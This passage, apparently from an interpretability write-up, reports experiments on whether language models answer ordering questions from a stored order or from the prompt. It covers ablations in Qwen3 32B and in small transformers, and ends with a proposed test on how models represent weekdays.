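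Language models had similar difficulties. Russin and colleagues compared prompts that confirmed a real-world order with prompts that reversed it, across 110 pairings of a model with a type of order. In 81 of these, the models' direct answers were more accurate when the prompt confirmed the order. When the prompt reversed it, longer step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in 98 of the 110. David and Fomin similarly found that models reliably counted several steps in the new order only when they wrote the steps out.

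The prompts may explain why the stored order seems weaker in David and Fomin's experiment. They state that the normal order does not apply, and the answer to a one-step question is next to the named day in the list. In Russin and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the statements in scrambled order and had to combine several of them to compare distant animals.

Russin and colleagues also intervened in Qwen3 32B, using US states ordered by population. They found the direction that encodes a state's rank and removed it at every layer. The model then became less accurate when answering from memory, but not when it reasoned about the prompt first. When they instead switched off 32 attention heads that attend to the relevant statements, accuracy after reasoning fell, while answers from memory hardly changed.

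Russin and colleagues trained small transformers that remained biased towards the order they had learned when a prompt reversed it. Removing the rank direction removed this bias, so in these networks, at least, the stored order was still present and was causing the errors.

Russin and colleagues trained such networks on 100 orders of the same items and varied how much the most common orders dominated. Networks that saw a few orders most of the time learned to answer from memory, while those that saw all the orders equally often learned to use the prompt. Across a broad range between these extremes, networks could do both. Ordinary text probably favors the usual order of weekdays overwhelmingly, so any model trained on it should have a strong stored order.

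The corresponding experiment for weekdays would state a new order in the prompt and remove the calendar circle at the weekday's token. If the circle interferes with the new order, removing it should improve direct answers about longer intervals. If the model uses the circle only to identify the day, removing it should make answers worse under both the calendar order and the new one.
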